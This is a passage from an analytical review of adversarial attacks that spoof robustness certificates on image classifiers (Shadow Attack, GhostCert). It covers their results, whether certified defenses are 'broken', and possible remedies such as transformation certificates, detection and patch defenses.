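Suppose the picture's saliency values add up to 8,000. A region of 5,000 pixels that contains half of that saliency scores 4,000/(8,000 + 5,000), or 0.31. A background region of 20,000 pixels with a saliency of 2,000 scores 0.07. A spot of 400 pixels, all with the maximum saliency of 1, scores only 0.05. The score favors regions that contain much of the saliency without much extra area. The five highest-scoring regions together form the mask m, which is 1 where the attack may change the picture and 0 elsewhere.

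The second part of the attack is projected gradient descent on noisy copies:

maximize Σ L(f(x + Δ_i + δ⊙m), y) subject to ‖δ⊙m‖₂ ≤ ε.

Here Δ_i is the noise in copy i, y is the true label, and δ⊙m is the perturbation with everything outside the mask set to zero. A targeted attack aims at a particular wrong label, so the search instead lowers the loss for that label. The formula does not require the perturbation to be smooth or gray. GhostCert relies on the small norm and the natural outlines to hide the change.

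The untargeted version pushes the image away from its true class without targeting a particular wrong class. Ghiasi and colleagues had avoided this approach because the votes might scatter over several classes. GhostCert's large radii show that the votes often gathered on one wrong class anyway.

### Results on ImageNet

Vo and colleagues tested GhostCert on three smoothed defenses:

- a single ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network;
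- an ensemble of three ResNet-50 networks, which averages their scores before voting;
- DensePure, which uses a diffusion model (a type of image generator) to remove the noise from each copy before a large transformer labels it.

They used noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 for the first two defenses, and only 0.25 and 0.5 for DensePure. For each defense and noise level, they selected 100 correctly labelled pictures, which covered 94 to 97 different classes on average. They ran GhostCert with norm limits of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. For comparison, they ran the original Shadow Attack and a modified version with the same limits.

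In the untargeted tests on the single network, GhostCert succeeded more often than both versions of the Shadow Attack at every noise level, and its spoofed radii were close to or above those of the clean images. The ensemble limited both versions of the Shadow Attack to a success rate of about 40%, lower than on the single network, but GhostCert reached almost 100% against it at σ = 0.25. On DensePure at the same noise level, GhostCert's success rate ranged from 30% to 100% depending on the limit, compared with 30% to 65% for the two Shadow Attack versions.

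Spoofed radii were not always larger than those of the source images, although the abstract describes them as larger. Against the ensemble at σ = 1.0, every attack's average spoofed radius was smaller than the average clean radius. On DensePure, GhostCert's radii were similar to the Shadow Attack's or slightly smaller, so its main advantage there was a higher success rate.

The untargeted success rates have the weakness already noted in the Shadow Attack's. The appendix to the extended version uses the same definition of success, which would count abstentions, so a rate of almost 100% could include images that received no certificate. The main text instead counts misclassified images.

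A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier certifies the particular label the attacker chose. Vo and colleagues tried one target per picture, the label of the next picture in the data set with a different label. Against the ensemble at σ = 0.25, GhostCert succeeded on more than 80% of the pictures and the Shadow Attack versions on little more than 20%. Success rates fell at higher noise levels. They ran no targeted tests on DensePure, so its resistance to targeted attacks is unknown.

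### Abstentions

In the targeted tests, Vo and colleagues also counted how often the classifier abstained. The table gives the percentages for the single network.

| Attack and norm limit | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostCert, 2 | 8 | 84 | 8 |
| GhostCert, 4 | 20 | 68 | 12 |
| GhostCert, 6 | 16 | 52 | 21 |
| GhostCert, 8 | 4 | 38 | 34 |
| GhostCert, 10 | 2 | 45 | 45 |
| Shadow Attack, no limit | 25 | 27 | 34 |

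An abstention cannot count as a success here, so these figures are upper bounds on the targeted success rate. At σ = 0.5, GhostCert succeeded on at most 16% of the images with a limit of 2, and at most 62% with a limit of 8. Small changes can sometimes spoof a certificate, but they often fail when the attacker wants a particular label.

The vote-share bound helps explain the abstentions. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, the clean picture had a radius of 0.40 and the target class had 1% of the votes. The true class could lose its majority after a move of about 0.40, but the target class could not gain one before 1.16. Between those distances, the classifier must abstain unless a third class has a majority. Vo and colleagues similarly conclude that many of the failed attacks ended near a boundary between classes.

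If this explanation is right, abstentions should first rise with the norm limit and then fall as more images reach the target class. They do so at σ = 0.25, but at σ = 1.0 they are still rising at the largest limit. The 84% abstention rate at σ = 0.5 is harder to explain, because the rate at the same limit is only 8% at both σ = 0.25 and σ = 1.0.

Because forced abstentions can disrupt a system, Vo and colleagues count them separately as denial-of-service attacks.

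### Two pictures compared with the minimum

Vo and colleagues show two images they attacked with both methods. The table compares the L2 norm of each change with the minimum r + R. The last column converts the norm to brightness steps (out of 255) as if the attack had changed all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 image equally.

| Picture and attack | Clean radius | Spoofed radius | Minimum change | Actual change | Steps per value |
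|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, GhostCert | 0.40 | 1.23 | 1.63 | 4 | 2.6 |
| First, Shadow Attack | 0.40 | 1.14 | 1.54 | 13.28 | 8.7 |
| Second, GhostCert | 0.58 | 1.23 | 1.81 | 6 | 3.9 |
| Second, Shadow Attack | 0.58 | 1.23 | 1.81 | 12.94 | 8.5 |

On the first picture, GhostCert's change was about 2.5 times the minimum, and the Shadow Attack's was 8.6 times. The minimum of 1.63 corresponds to about one brightness step per value, so the certificates alone do not rule out an invisible attack on a photograph of this size. On a CIFAR-10 picture, which has far fewer values, a change with the same norm would be about 7.5 steps per value.

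The average over the whole picture understates how strongly GhostCert changes the pixels it selects. If the mask covers a quarter of the first picture, the average change inside it is about 5 steps, compared with 2.6 overall. If the mask covers 9%, the average change inside it is about as large as the Shadow Attack's over the whole picture.

The difference between the spoofed radii is less meaningful than the difference in norm. With 1,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.5, the radius is 1.23, the maximum, if the classifier assigned every copy to the wrong class, and 1.14 if it assigned 998 of them. GhostCert's larger radius on the first picture therefore reflects a difference of two copies. With 100,000 copies, a unanimous result would give a radius of 1.91 and raise the minimum change from 1.63 to 2.31, so part of the gap between 1.63 and 4 may come from the small sample.

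GhostCert's norms may also be larger than necessary. As printed, its algorithm rescales the perturbation to the full limit at every step, even if a smaller one would do. The limits are 2 apart, so an image attacked at a limit of 4 might have received the same certificate at 3. The certification-aware attack does shrink its perturbations, but it allows the radius to shrink too. Moving the image back towards the original only until the radius fell to a chosen value, such as 1.0, would better estimate how much change a strong spoofed certificate requires, but neither paper reports such a search.

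### The user study

For each norm limit, Vo and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk ten pairs of pictures and asked which in each pair looked more natural. One picture in each pair came from GhostCert and the other from the Shadow Attack, in random order. One of the ten pairs was a control with an obvious alteration. They excluded workers who answered at random or finished in under a minute, which left nearly 50 workers at limits 2 and 10.

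| Norm limit | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose GhostCert | 74% | 69% | 58% | 60% | 62% |

Random choices would average 50%. The preference for GhostCert was clear at the two smallest limits and weaker at the larger ones. With only nine real pairs per limit, the choice of pictures could easily shift a result such as 58%. All the pairs came from successful attacks, and the pictures used at a limit of 2 may have been unusually easy to attack. Even at 74%, about a quarter of the choices favoured the Shadow Attack, although its changes in the two printed examples were two to three times as large as GhostCert's.

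### Do the selected regions help?

A mask cannot lower the smallest norm an attacker needs, because an attacker who may change the whole picture can also use any perturbation that fits inside the mask. It can only make a good perturbation easier to find or harder to see. The table shows the success rates from Vo and colleagues' test of masking on 20 pictures, against the ensemble at σ = 0.5.

| Pixels that the attack could change | Untargeted, limit 2 | Untargeted, limit 10 | Targeted, limit 10 |
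|---|---|---|---|
| Five highest-scoring regions | 35% | 90% | 30% |
| Three highest-scoring regions | 25% | 90% | 15% |
| Seven highest-scoring regions | 30% | 90% | 35% |
| Five random regions | 10% | 45% | 0% |
| A random half of all pixels | 33% | 90% | 5% |

With a limit of 2, no targeted attack succeeded with any mask. In the untargeted tests, a random half of the pixels did about as well as the five chosen regions, so saliency and natural outlines were not necessary for success. They may have helped in the targeted test, where the chosen regions succeeded on six pictures and the random pixels on one, but a difference of five pictures out of 20 is weak evidence. The 33% (33.33% in the paper) is impossible with 20 pictures, so at least one of these tests must have used a different number of pictures.

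The five random regions did much worse, but they may have covered less of the picture, since the tests did not hold the area constant. The tests also did not include an attack on the whole picture with the same norm limit, so it is unclear how much GhostCert gains from its regions and how much from dropping the Shadow Attack's penalties.

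## Does a spoofed certificate break the defense or only a misreading of it?

The Shadow Attack and GhostCert leave every certificate mathematically true, so whether they break a defense depends on how people use the certificates. Researchers compute certificates for test images to measure how robust a classifier is, and spoofing doesn't change those measurements. A system can also accept a new image's label only if it has a certificate, and spoofing can get a wrong label past that check.

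### The word "broken"

Both attack papers have "breaking" in their titles but make a milder claim in the text. Ghiasi and colleagues write that their attack does not invalidate the certificates but should warn anyone who treats them as a sign of a correct label. Vo and colleagues concede the same in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* and call their attack "a cautionary tale", though they also write of flaws in certified defenses.

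Ghiasi and colleagues describe what a certificate shows in three ways. In the introduction, they call it a guarantee that nobody has manipulated the image, which is too strong. In the abstract, they call it a guarantee that the image is not a norm-bounded adversarial example, but they give no size for the bound, and every change to an image has a finite norm, so this description doesn't exclude any change. Later they say more accurately that the image is not "an ε adversarial example in the chosen norm". Even that is true only if the term means a mislabelled image within ε of a clean image that the classifier labels correctly. By that definition, the brightened dog picture certified as a cat at 0.65 is an adversarial example of size 2.77, its distance from the clean picture, but not one of size 0.65.

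*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* defines an attacker's success through a game, as cryptographers do. The attacker submits pairs, each with a natural image and an altered version of it. A pair scores a point if the classifier gives the altered version the label the attacker wanted and the two images are no more than ε apart. With ε = 0.65, the brightened dog doesn't score because it is too far from the original image.

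A game about spoofing would need different rules. The attacker might win if people still see a dog, the classifier gives another label, and the certified radius is at least R. If the rules also limited the attacker's change to R, no attacker could win starting from a clean image that the classifier labels correctly. Without that limit, both published attacks often succeed. So the dispute over whether the defense is "broken" is mostly about whether a defender may assume a limit on the attacker. The coding errors that Tobler and colleagues found count as a break under either set of rules because they produced false certificates.

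### Certificates on a benchmark

Developers choose a benchmark's images and know their true labels. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) reported a network for handwritten digits with a proof that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could cause more than 35% error. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) proved a bound of 5.8% for the same pixel limit. Both bounds apply only to changes within that limit, so an attack that makes larger changes does not contradict them.

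Certified wrong labels also don't raise the usual scores. Certified accuracy doesn't count them as correct, and the average certified radius, as defined in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024), counts their radii as zero. Suppose a classifier labels three of four test images correctly, with radii of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and mislabels the fourth with a radius of 0.8. Its average certified radius is (0.3 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0)/4, or 0.45, and its certified accuracy at 0.5 is 50%. If an attacker spoofs a certificate for an altered copy of the second image, neither figure changes, because the test set contains the original.

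Some scores do not use the label. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021), another version of the paper on availability attacks, uses the share of test images that receive any certificate. In the example, that share is 75% at radius 0.5. Spoofing does not affect this score either, but it includes the classifier's own certified mistakes.

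Those mistakes can be common. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports both measures for randomized smoothing on ImageNet at σ = 0.5. At a radius of 0.14, 70% of the test images had a certificate, and 56% had one for the right label. About 14% of the images, or one in five of those with a certificate, had a certified wrong label without any attack. Certificates were still informative, since 80% of the certified labels were right, whereas Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier at the same noise level labelled only 57% of ImageNet test images correctly overall.

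A benchmark score predicts performance in use only if later images resemble the test images. Lorenz and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit this condition by poisoning 1% of a network's training data so that a hidden trigger in an image would make certification fail. Ordinary evaluation did not reveal the problem, but the trigger cut certified robustness by up to 95 percentage points. They concluded that developers cannot rely on benchmark results alone and that systems need to certify images at run time.

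### Accepting an image because it has a certificate

Certification researchers proposed run-time checks from the start. Wong and Kolter described a system that flags an image unless its bounds prove that no change of up to ε per value would alter the label. In their abstract, they promise that the method will detect all adversarial examples, though it will also flag some harmless images. They add in the body of the paper that this covers only norm-bounded changes and that the network "could still be predicting the wrong class". *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) again proposed checking inputs at run time, though it said researchers had so far used robustness checks only for evaluation.

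Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) say the standard use of a certificate is to test each incoming image, which an attacker may have altered. If the certificate holds, "we can safely use the prediction". Otherwise the system abstains. They state that this rule assumes the attacker knows the network and the clean image but changes the image by no more than r.

The networks in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, called GloRo networks, have the rule built in. They add a "reject" class to the usual ones. If K is the fastest rate at which each class score can change, the reject score is the highest value of

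rival's score + 2Kε

over all rival classes. The factor of 2 allows for the rival gaining Kε while the leader loses Kε. Suppose "cat" scores 5, "dog" scores 3, K is 2 and ε is 0.4. The reject score is 3 + 1.6, or 4.6, and the network answers "cat". If "dog" scored 3.5, the reject score would be 5.1 and the network would reject the image. During training, "reject" is never the right answer, so the network learns to give certified correct labels to its training images. Nothing in this training teaches it to reject altered images.

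Tobler and colleagues built their formally verified certifier for the same purpose, to check individual outputs of a network in use. It first computes limits on how fast the gaps between scores can change, then compares those limits with the scores for each new image. The second step does not use the image itself, so an altered image and a genuine one with the same scores get the same answer.

Zargarbashi and colleagues want to make such checks practical for large models. Their proxy certificate needs one run of the network instead of the 1,950 used for certification, but allows a small error rate. They set its threshold on a sample of unlabelled images that must resemble the clean images the system will receive.

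These systems make similar promises about an accepted image.

| System | Largest change by the attacker | What acceptance guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter's check | ε per value | The clean image has the same label |
| GloRo network built for radius ε | L2 norm of ε, or 2ε if the network also accepts the clean image | The clean image has the same label |
| Tobler and colleagues' certifier | L2 norm of ε | The clean image has the same label |
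| Standard rule with randomized smoothing | L2 norm of r | The clean image has the same label, apart from sampling error |
| Proxy certificate | L2 norm of r | On average, the system accepts a changed label for at most a chosen share of images (5% in the main test) |

The doubled limit for GloRo networks follows from the rule that two certified balls with different labels cannot overlap.

In every case, the accepted label is correct only if the classifier labels the clean image correctly. The proxy certificate's error rate, for example, counts only labels that an attacker changed with a perturbation of size at most r, so it excludes the classifier's own mistakes and labels changed by larger perturbations.

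An attacker who respects the limit can still cause rejections. *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes certified networks as run-time defenses and shows that this kind of check is always overcautious. Suppose a system accepts images with a certified radius of at least 0.5, and a clean image lies 0.7 from a straight boundary. An attacker who moves it 0.3 toward the boundary leaves a radius of 0.4, so the system rejects the image, even though its label is still right and no attacker limited to 0.5 could have changed it. Within the threat model, the system is therefore guaranteed to return either the clean image's label or a rejection.

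Spoofed certificates are a counterexample to a stronger claim by Lorenz and colleagues, who write that with run-time certificates, a difference between the test images and the images in use "can no longer cause a false sense of security".

These papers describe how researchers intend people to use certificates, but are not evidence that anyone relies on such a check in a working product. Cullen and colleagues write in their 2025 position paper that certification research has remained at a low level of technological readiness.

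### The charge of security theater

Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security", especially for users who do not follow the technical details. Security theater means measures that make people feel safe without protecting them much. Words like "certified" and "guarantee" suggest complete protection, and a company that believes them may see no need for other safeguards. Cullen and colleagues see a similar risk with differential privacy, a mathematical way to limit what data reveal about individuals, where companies may turn guarantees into advertising.

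They also point out that an attacker can choose a different norm. On a CIFAR-10 picture, an L2 certificate of 0.65 covers shifting every value by up to 0.65/√3,072, or about 3 brightness steps. It does not cover shifting every value by 8 steps, the larger of the two limits in the bound-propagation experiments. A user who sees only "certified, 0.65" would need to know the norm and the number of pixels to work this out.

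Cullen and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that a certificate improves security even if it does not make a system completely secure. They agree, but expect the false sense of security to draw attention away from other measures and make developers complacent. The second is that certification is still a tool for specialists, so researchers are not responsible for what the public expects. They reply that specialists need to know the limits too, and that managers without technical training may overestimate what a certificate means.

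This is partly a prediction about how people behave, and the paper has no survey of users and no case of a company dropping a safeguard because of a certificate. Cullen and colleagues call for studies of how the way certificates are presented affects users. There is better evidence that researchers overstate what certificates mean, including the claims by Lorenz and colleagues and the introduction to the Shadow Attack paper. GhostCert is not fully independent support for the charge, because Paul Montague co-wrote both it and the position paper.

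Their advice that users can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate is also doubtful, because a missing certificate does not show that anyone has attacked the image. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' ImageNet test, 30% of the unaltered images had no certificate at a radius of only 0.14.

No certification researcher appears to have published a reply devoted to the Shadow Attack, but they had made the case for certificates in earlier papers. Wong and Kolter wanted to end a cycle in which new attacks soon broke each new defense. They noted that many of the defenses at a recent conference had been broken before the reviews were finished. A certificate rules out every attack within its limit, including ones not yet invented.

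The protection can be substantial. Yan and Weng estimate that changing each pixel value by about a quarter of a brightness step is enough to alter an ordinary network's label for the median correctly labelled image. A system that accepts only labels certified at 8/255 raises the required change to more than 8 steps.

The weak point in this reply is the limit on how much an attacker can distort an image. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* suggests that such a limit is reasonable in some applications, but an attacker who supplies the whole image file can choose every pixel.

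Defenders can also argue that, for a given classifier, accepting only certified labels can remove wrong labels but cannot add any, because every spoofed label that passes the check would also have been accepted without it. The harm depends on what people do differently because of the check. Suppose a company's staff used to review all 1,000 images that arrive each day but now review only the 300 without certificates. An attacker can then avoid review by spoofing a certificate. If the staff had previously reviewed none of the images, the same check would catch some attacks that used to succeed.

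### Which claims the attacks refute

The attacks refute the claims that a certified image is free of manipulation and that a certified label is safe to use whatever the attacker does. They do not invalidate benchmark scores or run-time guarantees that state the limits they assume on the attacker. Wong and Kolter had already acknowledged that a certified label could be wrong. The Shadow Attack showed that an attacker could deliberately cause such errors, often with a large certified radius.

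Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that certificates are not always good indicators of "robustness or accuracy", and they write in an appendix that nobody should use them to measure robustness. Their experiments support the point about accuracy, but they go too far on robustness. The wrong labels were robust in the sense that the certificates prove, because no change within the certified radius would have altered them. The point about robustness holds only if "robustness" also includes resistance to large changes that look natural, which the certificates never covered.

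"Broken" is a fair description of the defense if the system accepts certified images from people who may alter them freely. Such a system uses the check to keep out labels that an attacker has changed, but an attacker can get such labels through without making any certificate false. The word is misleading if the system can limit alterations by some other means.

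## What could stop a wrongly labelled image from being trusted?

No known remedy stops every spoofed certificate. A system can reject images with unusual radii, certify more kinds of change, screen out unfamiliar images, warn of tampering, or keep its certificates secret. Each measure makes some attacks harder, but an attacker who knows about it can often work around it.

### Rejecting unusual radii

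The simplest rule is to reject images with small certified radii, which works only if spoofed radii tend to be smaller than legitimate ones. When Ghiasi and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers at σ = 0.25, the average radius was 0.30 for clean images and 0.31 for attacked ones, with the same standard deviation. If both sets of radii were normally distributed, a threshold of 0.30 would reject half of the clean images and 46% of the attacked ones.

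The rule looks better at σ = 1.0, where the averages were 1.04 for clean images and 0.64 for attacked ones. On the same assumption, a threshold of 1.0 would accept 53% of the clean images and 13% of the attacked ones. GhostCert, a stronger attack, removes most of this advantage. Against a single network at that noise level, its spoofed radii were close to the clean radii or above them.

A stricter threshold forces the attacker to make a larger change, but the published attacks already change images by much more than the certificates require. By the r + R bound, the threshold would have to be above 3.6 to rule out GhostCert's change of 4 to an image with a clean radius of 0.40. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, no image can reach that radius, so the system would reject every image.

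Rejecting images with unusually large certified radii would have caught some of the attacks. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.12, the radii of attacked images averaged 0.22 with almost no spread, while those of clean images averaged 0.14. A ceiling of 0.21 would have rejected about 98% of the attacked images and 11% of the clean ones. However, an attacker who knows the weights and the noise level can calculate the radius during the search and stop at a typical value.

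An attacker whose spoofed radius is too large can also move the image back towards the clean one. The radius changes gradually along the way, so an image that starts at 0.65 must pass through 0.47, the average for clean CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.5. The perturbation is also smaller at that point than it was at the start.

In a position paper, Cullen and colleagues (2025) suggest that radii might still help to rank images by risk, alongside other rules, automatic screening and human checks. An attacker who aims for a typical radius would get a typical ranking for the image, so the other checks would have to catch it.

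### Certifying more kinds of change

An L2 certificate of 0.65 covers only slight changes in brightness, although much larger ones leave a picture's content intact. To certify labels against such changes, Li, Weber and colleagues (2021) developed transformation-specific smoothing in *TSS*, which replaces the pixel noise of ordinary smoothing with random transformations. For brightness changes, for example, it makes many copies of the picture, adds a single random number to all the pixel values in each copy, and counts the labels the base classifier gives the copies.

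Suppose these random numbers have a standard deviation of 0.3 and one class gets at least 90% of the votes. The ordinary smoothing argument then applies in one dimension instead of 3,072 and certifies the label for every brightness shift up to 0.3 × 1.28, or about 0.38. On a CIFAR-10 picture, a shift that large has an L2 norm of about 21. The certificate would cover the dog brightened by 0.05 in the earlier examples.

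The calculation works because two brightness shifts in a row equal one larger shift. Repeated Gaussian blurs combine similarly. Rotations don't combine exactly, because redrawing a rotated picture on the pixel grid introduces small errors. The method therefore samples many rotation angles, computes an L2 certificate at each, and checks that these certificates also cover the angles in between.

The table shows the share of 500 test images that Li and colleagues could both label correctly and certify. The last column gives the accuracy of an ordinary ImageNet network under the same kind of attack. Without an attack, that network labelled 74.4% of images correctly.

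| Change | CIFAR-10, certified | ImageNet, certified | Ordinary ImageNet network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 87.0% | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast, ±40% each | 82.4% | 61.4% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian blur (squared radius up to 16 on CIFAR-10, 36 on ImageNet) | 63.6% | 51.6% | 8.2% |
| Rotation, ±30° | 63.6% | 30.4% | 37.0% |

The gains are large for brightness, contrast and blur, but for rotation on ImageNet, the certified classifier classified 37.8% of images correctly under attack, about the same as the ordinary network. Certifying one ImageNet image took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds.

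The Shadow Attack's perturbations belong to none of these families. One number describes a brightness shift or a rotation, and two describe a change in brightness and contrast, but the one-channel Shadow Attack can set 1,024 numbers on a CIFAR-10 picture. For example, it might brighten the left half by 0.05 and darken the right half by 0.05. The closest uniform brightness shift is zero, so the full L2 distance of 2.77 remains. Li and colleagues also certified combinations of rotation, brightness and arbitrary extra changes, but they limited the extra changes to an L2 norm of 0.05, about one fifty-fifth of that distance.

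A defender could extend the certificate to cover a new family of changes, made up of some kinds of soft shading. An attacker could then look for shading outside that family, or for shading that produces the same wrong label at every certified brightness. The wider certificate would still hold for a wrong label.

Li and colleagues certify a clean image against later changes, but an incoming image may already have been changed. A certificate computed for the received image protects the label only if it also covers the clean image, so the transformation must be reversible. An opposite shift undoes a change in brightness, unless some values have already reached black or white. More blurring cannot undo blur, so a blur certificate for a received image covers blurrier versions but not the sharp original.

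Training networks on transformations may help even without a certificate. Networks trained this way were more accurate than AugMix, then the leading method, on CIFAR-10 pictures with fog, frost and other damage, but did worse on ImageNet. Nobody appears to have tested the Shadow Attack on these networks.

Another option is to certify labels in a different distance. Levine and Feizi's *Wasserstein Smoothing* (2020) uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness moves and how far. This distance suits small shifts of detail better than broad shadows. Swapping black and white in the earlier picture of one-pixel stripes moves 512 units of brightness by one pixel in each color channel, a total of 512. The left-right shading above moves 25.6 units by 16 pixels, a total of about 410. The two changes are almost equally large in this distance, although the shading has an L2 norm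 20 times smaller.

A certificate based on a distance measure that matched human perception would cover any change that people overlook. If the match were imperfect, an attacker could look for changes that seem natural to people but are large by that measure.

### Screening out unfamiliar images

A system could also refuse to trust labels on images unlike its legitimate data. One way is to use the proven limits on confidence from *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein compute these limits during training and penalize high ones, using a collection of 50 million small photographs as the unfamiliar images.

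For example, a chimpanzee belongs to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A CIFAR-10 network trained with this method provably kept its confidence below 22.7% for every picture made by changing each value in one chimpanzee photograph by at most 0.01. It labelled 90.1% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 71.2% for a network trained with interval bounds to certify its labels against changes of up to 2/255 per value. The higher accuracy is possible because the method doesn't require labels on familiar images to be robust.

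The guarantee was weak when the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones. The researchers compared random images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes. The network was more confident on the CIFAR-10 image in 86% of pairs. When they replaced its confidence on the CIFAR-100 image with the proven limit on that confidence for changes of up to 0.01, the figure fell to 42%. With random noise in place of the CIFAR-100 images, the figure based on the proven limit was still 95%.

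*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) uses a certified network to separate familiar from unfamiliar images and a standard classifier to assign the labels. This keeps the classifier's accuracy high and adds little to the model's size.

Neither method guarantees low confidence on a shaded picture of a dog, because the proofs apply only around unfamiliar images. The classifier has to be confident about dogs, and photographs of dogs contain shadows too. The Shadow Attack also searches for a high probability of the wrong class, which would help its images pass such a confidence test. Developers could train the detector on Shadow Attack images, but it might then reject photographs with real shadows, and an attacker could search for shading that it accepts.

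### Why detection is not an easy way out

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proved that rejecting altered images and labelling them correctly are closely linked tasks, although rejection sounds easier because the system needs only to detect that something is wrong. In this proof, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an image. It is robust at distance ε around a clean image if it labels that image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε.

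Any such detector can be turned into a classifier that never needs to reject an altered image within ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the received image. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search within ε/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker has changed a clean dog picture by at most ε/2. The search in step 2 will find a picture that the detector accepts, because the clean picture is close enough and the detector accepts it. Any other picture the search finds is within ε/2 of the received one, and therefore within ε of the clean one. The detector would have rejected that picture if its label were wrong, so the label must be "dog".

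The result gives developers a way to check whether a claim about detection is plausible, but not a better classifier, because the search is impractical for a neural network. For example, a claim that a CIFAR-10 detector is 90% robust to changes of 8/255 per value implies a classifier that is 90% robust to changes of 4/255. The best known figure for such a classifier without extra training data was about 79%. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known.

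An inefficient classifier could in principle outperform all practical ones. Tramèr replies that robustness seems to depend more on the amount of training data than on computation, and the construction needs no extra data. Certified defenses fit this view, with one certified CIFAR-10 detector having a provable error within 3 percentage points of what the theory predicted from the best certified classifier.

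The proof holds for any measure of distance between images, including one that measures only soft gray shading. If a detector caught every harmful shadow up to a given strength, there would therefore also be a classifier that could correctly label pictures with shadows half as strong. The result doesn't rule out a detector that catches only some attacks, and it doesn't cover checks that use information from outside the image, such as a trusted record of where the file came from.

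The reverse construction is closer to existing certified systems. If a classifier is robust at ε/2, adding a detector that rejects every image with a differently labelled neighbor within ε/2 makes the two together robust at ε. A system that accepts only certified labels does approximately this. The construction gives no guarantee against changes larger than ε, including those in the published attacks.

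### Warnings about altered versions of a clean image

Patch defenses protect against an attacker who can change every pixel in one small region but nothing outside it, for instance by putting a sticker on a road sign. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) describes the basic system, which covers part of the picture with a gray square, classifies the covered copy, and repeats this with the square in many positions. Wherever the patch is, some of the squares hide it completely, so the attacker cannot influence the labels of those copies.

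Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *CrossCert*, define the guarantee in terms of a clean image x. If g gives the system's label, a detection certificate for x states:

for every patched version x′ of x, if g(x′) ≠ g(x), the system issues a warning for x′.

In the standard method, developers certify a clean image before deployment by checking that all its masked copies get the same label as the full image. In use, the system masks each image it receives in the same way and warns if any copy's label differs from the full image's. Suppose a patch changes a stop sign's label to "speed limit". One of the masks hides the whole patch, which makes that masked copy identical to the matching copy of the clean sign. The copy therefore gets the label "stop" instead of "speed limit", and the system warns.

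This differs from certifying the received image because the developers compute the certificate from the clean image, and an attacker who later submits a patched image cannot change that certificate. The share of clean test images with certificates estimates how often the warning will protect similar images in use. But a user sees only a label and sometimes a warning, so they cannot tell whether the clean version of a particular received image had a certificate.

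An attacker therefore has to avoid triggering an alert. If the clean image has a certificate and the patch is within the size limit, the attacker cannot change the label without triggering one. An attacker who can alter the whole image, however, can try to give every masked copy the same wrong label. The Shadow Attack's shading can cover the entire image, so no mask removes it. GhostCert changes only selected regions, but it changes several at once, and these defenses usually assume a single patch.

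The standard certificate also has a gap when the classifier already mislabels the clean image. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cliff warning sign that the classifier mistakes for a "no limit" sign. The system may warn about the unaltered sign, but an attacker could add a patch that keeps the wrong label and removes the warning. The definition above does not require a warning in this case because the label hasn't changed.

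The HiCert method uses the true label, which developers know for their test images. It certifies a clean image if every masked copy gets either the true label or a wrong label with confidence below a set limit. In use, it warns if any masked copy gets a different label from the full image or has confidence below the limit. If an attacker adds a patch to a certified image of a sign and the image gets a wrong label, the masked copy that hides the patch is still the same as it was before the attack. HiCert therefore gives a warning, because that copy has either the true label, which differs from the wrong one, or low confidence.

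On ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the picture, the gap between ordinary and certified accuracy was 0.1 percentage points for HiCert, compared with 9.1 for the previous best method. But the share of images with certificates isn't enough to judge a system's usefulness, because a system that warned about every image could certify all of them. Users also need to know how often it warns about unaltered images.

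CrossCert addresses unnecessary warnings by combining two methods that can each prove, for some clean images, that no patch will change the label. If both prove this for the same image and agree on its label, they will agree on every patched version, so the system will neither change the label nor warn. This guarantee, called unwavering certification, covered up to 44.68% of ImageNet test images and 78.75% of CIFAR-10 test images. For those images, an attacker limited to a patch cannot force the system to use a fallback the way GhostCert sometimes did by causing abstentions.

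### Keeping certificates private

*Et Tu Certifications* recommends that operators keep certificates and vote shares confidential, because its attack uses them to find smaller perturbations. Publishing a smoothing radius also reveals information about the votes. An attacker who can submit images but cannot see the network's weights could change an image slightly and check whether the radius falls. If the operator published only the label, the attacker would get no such feedback until the label changed.

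Keeping certification results secret does little against the published spoofing attacks, because an attacker who has the model's weights can run the certification procedure privately. The operator would have to keep the weights secret too to hinder this attacker.

Even then, an attacker could build a substitute network, find an image that gets a spoofed certificate from it, and hope that the real system would also certify the image. Neither the Shadow Attack paper nor *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* reports a test of this. The operator might also reveal something about the certificate by accepting some images and rejecting others.

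Keeping certificates private prevents users from checking them. In the position paper, Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model, and they also call for open certification code that others can audit. An operator could do both by publishing the code and keeping the results for individual images private.

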